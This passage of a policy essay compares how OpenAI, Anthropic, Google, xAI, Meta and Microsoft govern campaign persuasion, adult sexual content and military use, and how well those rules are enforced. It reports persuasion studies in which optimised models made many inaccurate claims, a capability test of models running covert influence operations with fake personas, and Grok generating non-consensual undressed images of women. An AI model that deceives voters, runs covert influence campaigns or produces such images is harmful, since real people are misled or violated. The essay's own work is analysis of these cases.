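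Nothing here is deceptive so far. The woman has good reason to care about burglary, and Mr Hale's vote is relevant to it. The message appeals to fear, but fear is sometimes reasonable. A doctor who tells a smoker about lung cancer frightens him, but the information is true and helps him.

If burglaries in the district have halved in ten years, and the campaign left this out to make her think they were rising, she will probably end up with the false belief it intended. The campaign will then have deceived her without writing anything false. Anthropic's ban on "misleading" information is broad enough to cover this, but a reviewer who saw only the message would not know that anything was missing.

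Or suppose the figures are fair and complete, but the campaign sends them at midnight, every night for a week, because its data show she is most anxious then. It is relying on her anxiety to persuade her where the facts alone would not. That is manipulation, and Anthropic's clause on impairing decisions might apply. OpenAI would refuse all three versions because the message is individualised.

The honest version still has a drawback, separate from deception and manipulation. Mr Hale will never see a letter sent to one house, so he can't answer it as he could a poster in the high street. The campaign could also promise the woman lower taxes and her neighbour higher spending, each time quoting a real commitment and leaving out the other. Tailoring weakens the public argument that voters and opponents rely on to expose such omissions. Requiring the campaign to publish every version of a message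 would solve most of the problem and still let it write to her about burglary.

### What the persuasion experiments found

How much protection voters need depends partly on how persuasive AI is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, then discussed it with a model that argued for one side. The researchers compared participants' final views with those of a control group and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

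Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with information. Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than one point on a 100-point scale. A conversation was roughly 40 to 50 per cent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. The models moved opinion by about 16 points with the most persuasive combination of settings.

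Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose, and in that strongest combination about 30 per cent of the models' claims were inaccurate. Nobody had asked the models to lie, but they were pushed to produce many factual claims quickly, and a larger share of those claims was wrong.

A year later, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because participants can change a questionnaire answer without giving anything up. But everyone had to communicate in text, so the canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces, or benefit from people finding it awkward to shut a door on them.

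The evidence on tailoring is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either a person or the model. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and party, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were about 81 per cent higher than in a debate with a person. Without those facts, its advantage was not statistically significant. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested 8,587 participants and found that GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its untailored ones. The larger experiments suggest a small effect. The effect could be larger in practice, because a campaign with a data broker's file knows more about a voter than any of these researchers did, but nobody has shown that it is.

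All these numbers probably overstate the effect chatbots would have in an election. The participants were paid and stayed to the end of the conversation, whereas voters can close a campaign chatbot that bores them. Rival campaigns would also use similar tools and partly cancel out each other's effects.

### Which rule fits the evidence

The evidence gives little support to a ban on honest leaflets. In 59 randomised experiments, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that political advertisements had small effects regardless of message or recipient. Having a model draft a leaflet does not make it more dangerous. Anthropic was right to let the pensioner write to her council, and OpenAI could safely let a candidate put in a leaflet what it already lets her say.

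AI persuades best in conversation, and OpenAI bars campaigns from offering chatbots to voters. Anthropic allows an honest campaign chatbot if it discloses that it is an AI. A campaign that tuned the chatbot to win votes would tend to make it less accurate, even without intending to deceive anyone. Anthropic's rule against false information would cover the errors, but they would be scattered over thousands of private conversations, where neither Anthropic nor the opposing candidate would be likely to notice them. OpenAI's ban on the whole product is crude, but OpenAI can tell when someone has broken it.

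OpenAI said in January 2024 that it was waiting to learn how well its tools could personalise persuasion. The experiments undermine that reason for restricting tailored messages, because the best evidence so far is that personalising adds rather little. The case for restriction now rests more on privacy and on the opponent's chance to reply, neither of which depends on how many votes the messages win.

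The companies agree on barring deliberate deception, and the evidence about it is the most worrying. Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run a covert influence operation, using fake people to sway opinion, without human prompting. With the safeguards removed, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction. Such an operation could use Dean.Bot's methods without the notice that told visitors they were talking to a machine.

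A developer that followed the evidence would permit leaflets, speeches and letters to officials, so OpenAI's rule is too strict on leaflets. The same developer would refuse deception outright, and would keep chatbots away from voters until the campaign could show that the chatbots stayed accurate when used to win votes. Anthropic's rule on these chatbots is probably too lenient.

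## Why do developers disagree about sexual content for adults?

OpenAI's usage policy is looser than Anthropic's on sexual content, although it forbids campaign leaflets that Anthropic allows. Anthropic forbids all sexually explicit content, while OpenAI's usage policy has no general ban. ChatGPT still declines to write erotica because OpenAI's separate specification for how the model should behave rules it out. OpenAI promised in 2025 to change that, but it hasn't.

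Developers disagree about stories and chats that involve only imaginary adults and are written for an adult who asked for them. All the developers compared here forbid child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of real people who haven't agreed to them. None proposes to relax those rules, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced new tools against child abuse material in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Unlike a fake nude, which wrongs the woman it shows, a story about invented lovers depicts nobody who could be wronged.

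### From a ban to a promise

In March 2023 OpenAI's usage policy disallowed "adult content, adult industries, and dating apps", with an exemption for sex education. Most dating apps contain nothing explicit, so OpenAI apparently wanted to avoid certain kinds of business as well as explicit text. The January 2024 rewrite dropped the reference to dating apps but still barred people who built products on OpenAI's models from making sexually explicit tools.

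OpenAI was also reconsidering what the model itself should write. In May 2024 it published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and wrote that it was exploring whether it could "responsibly provide" sexual content to adults, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'*. The February 2025 version banned erotica except in appropriate "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts". In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, one user wondered whether ChatGPT would now write explicit material, while another thought the same sentence plainly ruled it out. The confusion is understandable, since any erotic story is creative. By October OpenAI had replaced "creative" with "artistic", which narrows the exception but still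 leaves the model to determine what counts as art.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) includes a test case in which a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model should write a story with plenty of tension and no explicit detail. A separate rule lets the model rework text the user supplies. A novelist could paste in her own explicit chapter and have ChatGPT translate it or correct the grammar, but ChatGPT should not add another scene. OpenAI reasons that reworking something the user already has adds very little risk.

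OpenAI published that version on 27 October 2025. Two days later it brought in a usage policy with no general ban on adult content. From then on, a user who got an explicit story out of ChatGPT did not break the usage policy merely by doing so, but the model still wasn't supposed to write it. (Tricking the model would break a different rule, against circumventing safeguards.)

The OpenAI policy in force since November 2026 still has no general ban on sexual content for adults. OpenAI forbids users to expose minors to sexual content, engage in underage sexual roleplay or make non-consensual intimate content. It also forbids using its services for "sexual violence", but doesn't explain whether that includes a rape scene in a crime novel.

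### The adult mode that never arrived

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He defended the plan by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he hadn't warned his staff, and OpenAI had introduced a board of advisers on users' wellbeing only hours earlier. The mode would have produced erotica only as text.

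OpenAI moved the launch to early 2026 and then, in March, paused the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several obstacles. OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to train them to produce it reliably. Models trained on data that included sexual material also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Investors asked why the company should risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

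The advisers had learned of the plan in January. Sherwood News, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that they were "furious" and unanimously opposed it. A policy executive who had also spoken out against the mode later lost her job, though OpenAI denies any connection, according to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*.

OpenAI now wanted to do long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Six months later the mode still had no launch date, and Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported for Brazilian readers that the existing restrictions still applied.

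OpenAI announced its erotica mode when Altman expected it to increase growth and revenue, and shelved it after investors decided the gain would be small. The company never concluded that erotica was wrong. Altman may have been sincere about adults' freedom, since the technical and safety problems were real, but the decisions suggest that the company wasn't willing to spend much on that freedom.

### What the other developers refuse

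Anthropic has always prohibited sexual content, but its wording has changed. Its 2023 policy banned "content meant for sexual gratification", including descriptions of sex, which arguably left room for a love scene in a serious novel. The current policy drops the reference to gratification and forbids users to "depict or request sexual intercourse or sex acts", with no exception for art or medicine. Read literally, the rule would ban a good deal of ordinary literature. It would also stop a student nurse from asking how conception happens, though Anthropic surely doesn't intend that.

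Anthropic is much more permissive about violence in fiction than about sex. It forbids users to "promote, trivialize, or glorify" graphic violence, but a novelist may still have Claude describe a murder, though not a sex scene. OpenAI's Model Spec, by contrast, puts erotica and extreme gore under the same rule.

Anthropic and OpenAI also treat gambling differently. In 2023 Anthropic told users not to "gamble or bet on sports". Its current policy no longer mentions gambling but still bans erotic chats. OpenAI still bans gambling for real money but has dropped its general ban on adult content. The two companies sell similar products under much the same laws, so outside pressure is unlikely to explain both choices. Each company has made its own judgement about which of these lawful activities is more objectionable.

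Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 forbids sexually explicit content created for pornography or sexual gratification, but the company may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Anthropic's abandoned wording was similar, but it left room for serious novels only implicitly. Artistic purposes are hard to separate from gratification because people often write erotica with both in mind.

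In October 2025, days after Altman's announcement, Mustafa Suleyman said that Microsoft would not provide erotica and that other companies would.

xAI is one of those companies. Its Grok chatbot has a "Spicy" mode, and NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora* describes its animated characters and sexual conversations. These products serve the same market that OpenAI had hoped to enter.

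### The Grok images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group hadn't looked at the users' requests, so the larger figure includes an unknown number of images of invented or consenting adults.

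xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily cut off access to Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January 2026, as did California's attorney general and the European Commission.

As legislators act against non-consensual intimate imagery, a developer's ban on it increasingly restates the law. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain went further in February 2026 and made it an offence to create such an image of an adult or to ask for one. Explicit fiction about invented adults remains lawful in both countries,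 so a developer that bans it is still making its own judgement.

Thubron connects the scandal with the doubts of OpenAI's investors, who had seen what happened to a rival. Their business worry is understandable, but it is a weak argument against OpenAI's plan because Grok altered photographs of real people, whereas ChatGPT would have written text. The objection that the women in Grok's pictures hadn't consented doesn't apply to a story in which nobody real appears.

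The scandal does count against allowing sexual content carelessly. A model that is good at producing sexual content needs reliable limits on whom it depicts, and OpenAI's engineers had found such limits hard to build even for text.

### Adult freedom and other people's disgust

Altman compared his plan to the age ratings on films. Those ratings let adults watch films that children may not, and we don't think a cinema endorses everything it shows. If a private story harms nobody and the reader has chosen it, a company that withholds it seems to be putting its own taste in place of the customer's.

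This is a good argument for permitting such stories but not for obliging a company to write them. A publisher may turn down pornography, and a cinema may show only family films, without acting as the moral police. Altman's phrase would be more accurate if every capable model declined the same scenes, because software companies would then have decided which parts of human life novelists who rely on these tools could easily write about.

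Offence gives developers little reason to refuse sexual content to adults. Feinberg thought offence counted for less when unwilling people could easily avoid it, and nobody comes across another person's private chat by accident. A company can deal with accidental exposure by leaving sexual content off until an adult turns it on. Some people are offended merely by knowing that others enjoy such content, but refusing it on those grounds would also justify removing much of the fiction in any bookshop.

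### Does erotic chat make people dependent?

OpenAI's advisers were mainly worried about users becoming attached to ChatGPT. One of them, thinking of people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to it, feared that the company would create a "sexy suicide coach". By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Those lawsuits concern the ordinary chatbot, which wasn't supposed to write erotica.

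The experimental evidence is limited. Fang and colleagues, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but the participants chose how long to spend on it, so loneliness may have caused the use. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, and people who discussed personal matters became slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but tended to be less dependent. None of the assigned conversations was erotic, so the study doesn't show whether erotic conversation would make dependence worse.

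The worry is at least plausible, because a companion that is always available, never gets tired and never refuses could make human relationships look like hard work. If a user can no longer stop, the choice to continue is not fully voluntary, and even Feinberg would accept some restraint. But this is a reason to limit long erotic relationships with a chatbot. It has very little bearing on a short story, which ends and gives the reader no prompt to return the next day.

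How explicit the content is may not matter much either. A chatbot that tells a lonely man every night that it loves him could make him more attached to it than one that writes a single obscene scene and stops. OpenAI's version for teenagers addresses attachment more directly. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that it bars romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. However, the charity Common Sense Media tested the teenage version and found that it still behaved like a friend. When testers posing as a teenager mentioned friends who thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied that they did not have to stop.

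A developer worried about dependence should therefore regulate companionship, for adults as well as teenagers. A ban on explicit words would block a romance novelist's sex scenes but still allow a chatbot to act as a devoted companion.

### Telling adults from children

An adult mode needs a way to keep children out. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* announced a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. At one point the system misclassified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

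About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT every week, so an error rate of 12 per cent could admit up to 12 million of them. The number would probably be lower, because many teenagers give their true age when they sign up and get the restricted version without any age prediction. Even a tenth of 12 million would be more than a million children.

The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* describes a newer test, which Common Sense Media published in October 2026. Over a week, testers used accounts registered to adults to send 982 prompts that a teenager might write, about homework, puberty and needing a lift from their parents. In some, they stated outright that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved an account to the teenage version. OpenAI's system also considers how long an account has existed and how someone uses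 it, so a week of prompts may have provided too little evidence, though the system shouldn't need much more when a user says she is 13.

OpenAI could reduce the error by treating every user whose age is in doubt as a child, though this would turn away more adults. It could also demand an identity document, which would work better but would create a record linking real names to sexual fantasies. A leak of that record could do more harm than the stories. Neither option is obviously unacceptable, and adults who dislike showing a document could go without the mode.

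The failure of age checks is the best reason for OpenAI's delay. It doesn't explain Anthropic's ban, which also applies to business customers who have verified that all their readers are adults.

### Shops, banks and the choice of a trade

Developers also depend on companies that have their own rules on sexual content. Apple forbids "overtly sexual or pornographic material" in its App Store. In July 2025 the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games under pressure from payment companies, which campaigners had lobbied. A developer that sells mostly to businesses has little reason to risk a dispute with payment companies over erotica.

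Pressure from shops and banks doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though. Apple sells explicit novels in its own bookshop, and its App Store has carried Grok, which is far less restrained than what OpenAI was planning. Shops and banks seem to worry more about pictures than about prose, so their rules better explain why a developer would leave out images than why it would refuse text.

The remaining argument is the one Suleyman relied on, that a company is free to choose its work. This argument is especially strong here because readers can easily get erotica elsewhere.

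The way Anthropic presents the rule makes this defence harder. According to its current policy, the rules are meant to prevent "real-world harm" and promote responsible use. If the company simply doesn't want to write erotica, it could list that separately as a service it doesn't offer. By listing erotic chats among its universal prohibitions, alongside child abuse and human trafficking, it invites readers to ask who is harmed.

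### Why defence work but not erotica?

OpenAI's principles leave room for it to support offensive military operations, and Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations, yet neither company wants its model to write an explicit love scene on request. This seems backwards if we judge each use by the worst that could happen, because a mistake in a military operation can kill a family, while a mistake in a love scene is usually only embarrassing.

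One defence is that military work can do far more good than erotica, since an army may prevent an invasion. That may justify accepting the Pentagon as a customer, but it isn't a reason to refuse the novelist. Erotica's benefit is pleasure, which is small, but developers already help people write limericks for the same benefit.

A better reason is that a company can know who its customer is. The Pentagon is a single institution with lawyers, trained staff and a negotiated contract, and somebody can in principle hold it to account. An erotic chatbot would be open to hundreds of millions of strangers, some of them 13 years old and some desperately lonely. A cautious company may reasonably be more willing to accept a dangerous task from a customer it can vet than a milder one from customers it can't identify. But the same reasoning would favour an exception for a publisher of adult novels, whose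 editors could check every page. Anthropic makes exceptions only for governments, though a good novel might pass OpenAI's test of benefiting society.

A company might also deny that it is ranking military work against erotica. A surgeon may decline to do tattoos without thinking them worse than surgery. Similarly, Microsoft can sell to armies and leave erotica to others simply because it prefers one trade to the other. This answer is consistent, but a company that gives it can't also claim that its refusals show where the serious moral dangers are.

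Employees' moral objections don't explain the ordering either. Staff objected to erotica at OpenAI and to classified military work at Google, but only OpenAI dropped the work. OpenAI gave up a product that its investors thought would earn little, whereas Google, by refusing, would have risked the treatment that Anthropic had received. The companies' decisions may have depended more on what they stood to lose by refusing than on the strength of the moral objection.

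Developers that accept some defence work can justify refusing erotica in a public chatbot until they can tell children from adults. Refusing it in written fiction is much harder to justify, because a developer that trusts an army to keep a human in charge of its weapons could also trust a publisher to check its readers' ages.

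## How far do the written rules govern the work that is done?

In June 2023 OpenAI's usage policy banned military use, yet a Pentagon agency was preparing to experiment with OpenAI's models. It could do this without breaking the ban by getting the models from Microsoft.

A rule prevents work only if somebody would have done the work without it. If the work goes on much as before, the rule only declares a position. That still has some value, since employees and journalists can hold the company to it. But a company that wants credit for refusing a kind of work should be able to show that it took no part in it. If the company also claims to protect people, it should be able to show that less of the work got done.

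### OpenAI's models by way of Microsoft

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reported that Microsoft was opening GPT-4 and the older GPT-3 to government customers, who could use them to write code or summarise field reports. An official at the Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, confirmed that the centre would experiment with the models. OpenAI kept its ban on military use for another seven months.

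That October, Microsoft gave a presentation at a Pentagon training seminar. On one slide, it proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, according to The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024). Software for detecting tanks might, for example, learn from thousands of generated aerial images of tank columns. Microsoft said the Pentagon had not begun doing this. OpenAI said it had no part in the pitch and no evidence of such use.

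In March 2026 WIRED reported, from unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Azure in 2023. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the government that year, but not when the Pentagon got access, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. The official who spoke to Bloomberg at the time makes the report credible, though unnamed sources alone would be thin evidence. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon went beyond experiments. OpenAI's ban made no exception for harmless work such as summarising research papers.

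Microsoft told The Intercept that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract. If so, OpenAI's ban on using its tools for weapons or to cause injury didn't cover Microsoft's customers, and the Pentagon broke no rule. When asked about Microsoft's pitch to the Pentagon, OpenAI's spokesperson nevertheless cited that ban, which was reassuring only if it applied to those customers.

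OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to apply the ban to its own customers. Whether it did is not public, and Klyman found it unclear how far such partnership contracts alter developers' policies in general. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so OpenAI may not have been able to insist. But OpenAI knew that Microsoft was a defence contractor, and it presumably earned money when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, so the ban stopped it from selling directly to the Pentagon but did not keep it out of military work.

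Resale can also hide a developer's role after the developer has dropped its ban. Fortune (2024) noted that a set of defence contracts did not name OpenAI, but that its work might be hidden behind partners listed as the primary contractor. GPT-4 was central to an arrangement that Microsoft and the software company Palantir made with defence and intelligence agencies in August 2024.

### Llama and the Chinese army

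In November 2024, Reuters reported on Chinese military research that used Meta's Llama without a reseller's involvement. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had further trained a Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions.

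Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. That was true, but Meta could not recall the copies, and a lawsuit against the Academy of Military Science in a Chinese court would have been hopeless. A Meta executive also told Reuters that 100,000 records was a tiny amount, since developers train such models on trillions of tokens, or fragments of text. The comparison is misleading because Meta had already done the expensive training, and adapting a finished model takes far less data. This is a large part of the appeal of open weights.

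A better reason for calm is that publishing a paper on ChatBIT does not mean the researchers had a working system, and nobody has shown that Chinese soldiers used it.

The clause had apparently stopped only the American contractors whom Meta soon exempted, and for the Chinese researchers it was just a statement of Meta's position. Any rule that relies on the customer's honesty will tend to have this weakness, which is more serious when the developer can't close an account.

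### What outsiders can see of classified work

On a classified network, the developer may know little more than the public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, and that he said he did not know. A strike planned with Claude would not necessarily have crossed either of Anthropic's red lines. But if a company can't tell whether its model was used in a strike, it also can't tell whether a human approved the target. Asking is risky too, since the Pentagon held Anthropic's reported questions about the Maduro operation against the company.

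The public can't easily read the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept had to sue to get more than 400 pages of paperwork on them, and the government had blacked out much of it. The legible parts describe a closer partnership than the companies had announced. All four agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join it in simulated crises and forecast the risks of future models.

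OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work alongside the military, including at the combatant commands that direct American operations. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which may say who checks that the Pentagon respects the red lines, but the government redacted the section's entire text. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but their contracts for classified work, which the government had not yet handed over by September, may have one.

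One document described special OpenAI models for national security that would "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed contract, then hours later told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and that OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon says that no active contract contains the phrase.

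OpenAI may be telling the truth, since the Pentagon's lawyers could easily have sent the wrong file. But a paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted some version of the document with the same number. The final contract has a passage under the same heading, but the government has redacted its text, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of what it agreed to.

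A refusal is one of the few ways a developer can enforce a limit without watching the customer. When OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" for ChatGPT on the Pentagon's platform, the standard guardrails stayed in place and the model might still have refused some requests, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. The Pentagon has a fair reason to want fewer refusals, as the public health agency's trouble with Claude showed. But once the model rarely refuses, enforcing a red line depends on the contract's wording and on someone being able to notice a breach.

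It isn't clear who could check whether military AI follows the written rules. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, writes that Congress and the public often can't see whether military AI complies with the laws of war. It adds that many of the systems are proprietary, so even the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor them. Journalists sometimes have to rely on leaks to learn the terms themselves. The Commercial Dispatch, for example, relied on an unnamed person familiar with one company's agreement to report that it called for human oversight of autonomous missions.

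The need to keep military operations secret is a poor reason to hide a supplier's limits on how its AI is used. The Pentagon publishes its own directive on autonomous weapons, so publishing a clause on the same subject would hardly help an enemy. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, thought OpenAI could settle doubts about its deal only by releasing the contract.

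### The campaign messages of 2023

Enforcement can be weak even in an ordinary chatbot, where secrecy is no excuse. OpenAI's policy of March 2023 banned campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. That August, The Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump, and it wrote one about economic growth, jobs and a safe environment for their families. The newspaper also asked it to persuade a city dweller in their twenties to vote for Joe Biden, and it listed ten policies that might appeal to young voters, including student debt relief.

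OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working on technical safeguards but did not want to block harmless requests, such as a campaign against disease or a small firm's advertising. Harmless requests can be hard to distinguish from political ones, since an honest marketing department also writes for suburban women in their forties. But that doesn't explain these two results, because both requests named a candidate and asked for votes, and a fairly simple filter could have caught them.

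The test showed that the model didn't refuse, but not that OpenAI failed to enforce its rule. The company might have been watching for accounts that produced thousands of such messages, and a reporter's two prompts would not have been flagged. Testing enforcement would have meant running a mock campaign for a few weeks to see whether OpenAI closed the account. The removal of Dean.Bot shows that OpenAI could act quickly against a public website, but a consultant who pasted ChatGPT's messages into ordinary emails would have been much harder to find.

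### What companies disclose about enforcement

Developers could answer many of these questions by publishing their records. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of American university researchers has produced since 2023, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose. In the third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies, with these results for the main developers discussed here:

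| Developer | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 58 | 41 |

The fall partly reflects a harder test, because 55 of the 100 questions were new and the researchers made some of the old ones stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. IBM scored 95, so a high score was possible. However, IBM sells mainly to businesses and may find openness easier than a company with hundreds of millions of anonymous users.

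Two of the questions concern how the developer enforces its acceptable-use policy and whether it publishes statistics on enforcement. Wan and colleagues added the second when they dropped earlier questions about whether developers justified their decisions and allowed appeals. The change is useful here because statistics could show whether a company catches any users who break its policy, whereas an appeals procedure shows how it treats users it has already caught.

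Each question is worth one point, so a developer could keep all its enforcement figures secret and still score 99 out of 100. The Index also measures only disclosure, so a company that enforces almost none of its rules could still earn the point by publishing thorough statistics.

### Where the rules did bind

Developers close accounts and describe some of the cases in periodic threat reports. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of accounts, probably in China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a tool that monitored social media. The users said the tool sent Chinese authorities reports on protests in Western countries, a claim OpenAI had not confirmed.

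Most cases in such reports involve fraud, hacking or covert propaganda, which nearly every developer forbids and which are often crimes. They are evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic look for abuse, but they reveal little about rules against lawful work. The monitoring tool case is more informative, because working for the Chinese authorities is presumably lawful in China. OpenAI enforced its own judgement in that case, but it gave up very little by doing so, since it doesn't offer ChatGPT in China.

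The case also shows the limits of an account ban. OpenAI's investigators thought the tool was based at least partly on Llama. OpenAI could stop helping the tool's developers with their code, but nobody could withdraw the model the tool ran on.

Refused contracts are better evidence that a rule is binding, because the developer gives up business to follow it. Anthropic lost its place in the Pentagon's plans because of its two limits. The German broadcaster DW reported that in spring 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements for its classified networks with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic had also turned away contractors who wanted Claude for federal surveillance work, and Microsoft withdrew services it was already selling to Unit 8200.

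These refusals kept the companies out of some work but may not have stopped it, since both customers had other suppliers. That is enough for a developer that only wants to avoid taking part, but one that refuses in order to protect the people under surveillance has achieved much less, perhaps only a delay.

### Evidence that would settle the question

OpenAI draws a similar distinction in its own favour, contrasting its safeguards with other developers' reliance on usage policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. OpenAI is right that a filter can block requests that a written policy can't. But a company can loosen a filter without telling anyone, while changes to a published policy can be traced. OpenAI's engineers are also there to help the military use the system, so they may be reluctant to inspect how it does so.

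To support its claim, OpenAI could let an independent examiner with a security clearance test the Pentagon's version of the model with requests that cross the red lines, and publish how often the safeguards stopped them. The examiner would need to try disguised requests as well as blunt ones, because a customer who wants to track a protester will probably not mention the protest.

For public products, developers could report how many accounts they warned or closed under each clause, but these counts would need careful interpretation. If OpenAI closed no accounts for political campaigning in an election year, campaigners might have obeyed the rule, or OpenAI might not have looked for violations. Tests by outsiders would help show which explanation was right. If researchers ran a hundred mock campaigns and OpenAI caught ninety, a low count of real offenders would suggest that few campaigners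 had broken the rule.

Developers could also test a rule's effect by comparing usage before and after its repeal, using records they probably already have. Anthropic dropped its general ban on campaigning in September 2025. If the share of Claude's work devoted to honest campaign leaflets then jumped, the ban had probably been keeping such work away, but if the share barely moved, the ban had done little beyond stating Anthropic's position. Elections would distort the comparison, so Anthropic would have to compare similar points in the electoral calendar. The Transparency Index already asks developers for an anonymised breakdown of what people use their models for.

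The same comparison for OpenAI's old military ban would also require Microsoft's figures. If, as Microsoft says, the ban never applied to Azure, then deleting it in January 2024 probably did not increase the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's models there.

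## Whose values do the policies express, and who should set them?

A developer's policy staff, lawyers and executives decide questions such as whether ChatGPT may write a campaign leaflet, without a vote by users. Investors can press them to change course, and employees sometimes protest. Klyman writes that developers draw up their policies without input from users or outside partners, largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. Many also reuse another organisation's text, which makes it less likely that anyone has thought about each clause, so some rules may not express anyone's values in particular.

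The drafters can easily overlook people whom a rule affects. Klyman gives the example of a sex worker who would like a chatbot to answer her clients, which might spare her some harassment. A ban on sexual content prevents this. If the ban also stops her from making intimate images of herself, fakes that other people make without her consent may come to dominate the market for her likeness. Bans on drug-related content can also obstruct services that try to make addiction less dangerous. A company lawyer who wants to keep pornography and drug dealing off the platform has little reason to think of either case.

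### Developers outside the United States

The French company Mistral resembles its American rivals. In April 2024 its terms named weapons among the prohibited uses. Ten months later it announced that it would develop AI for defence with Helsing, a German company that makes military software and attack drones. Mistral can do both because it may give a partner permission that it withholds from the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The argument that democracies should lead in AI applies as well to France as to the United States, though in France it also supports not depending on the United States.

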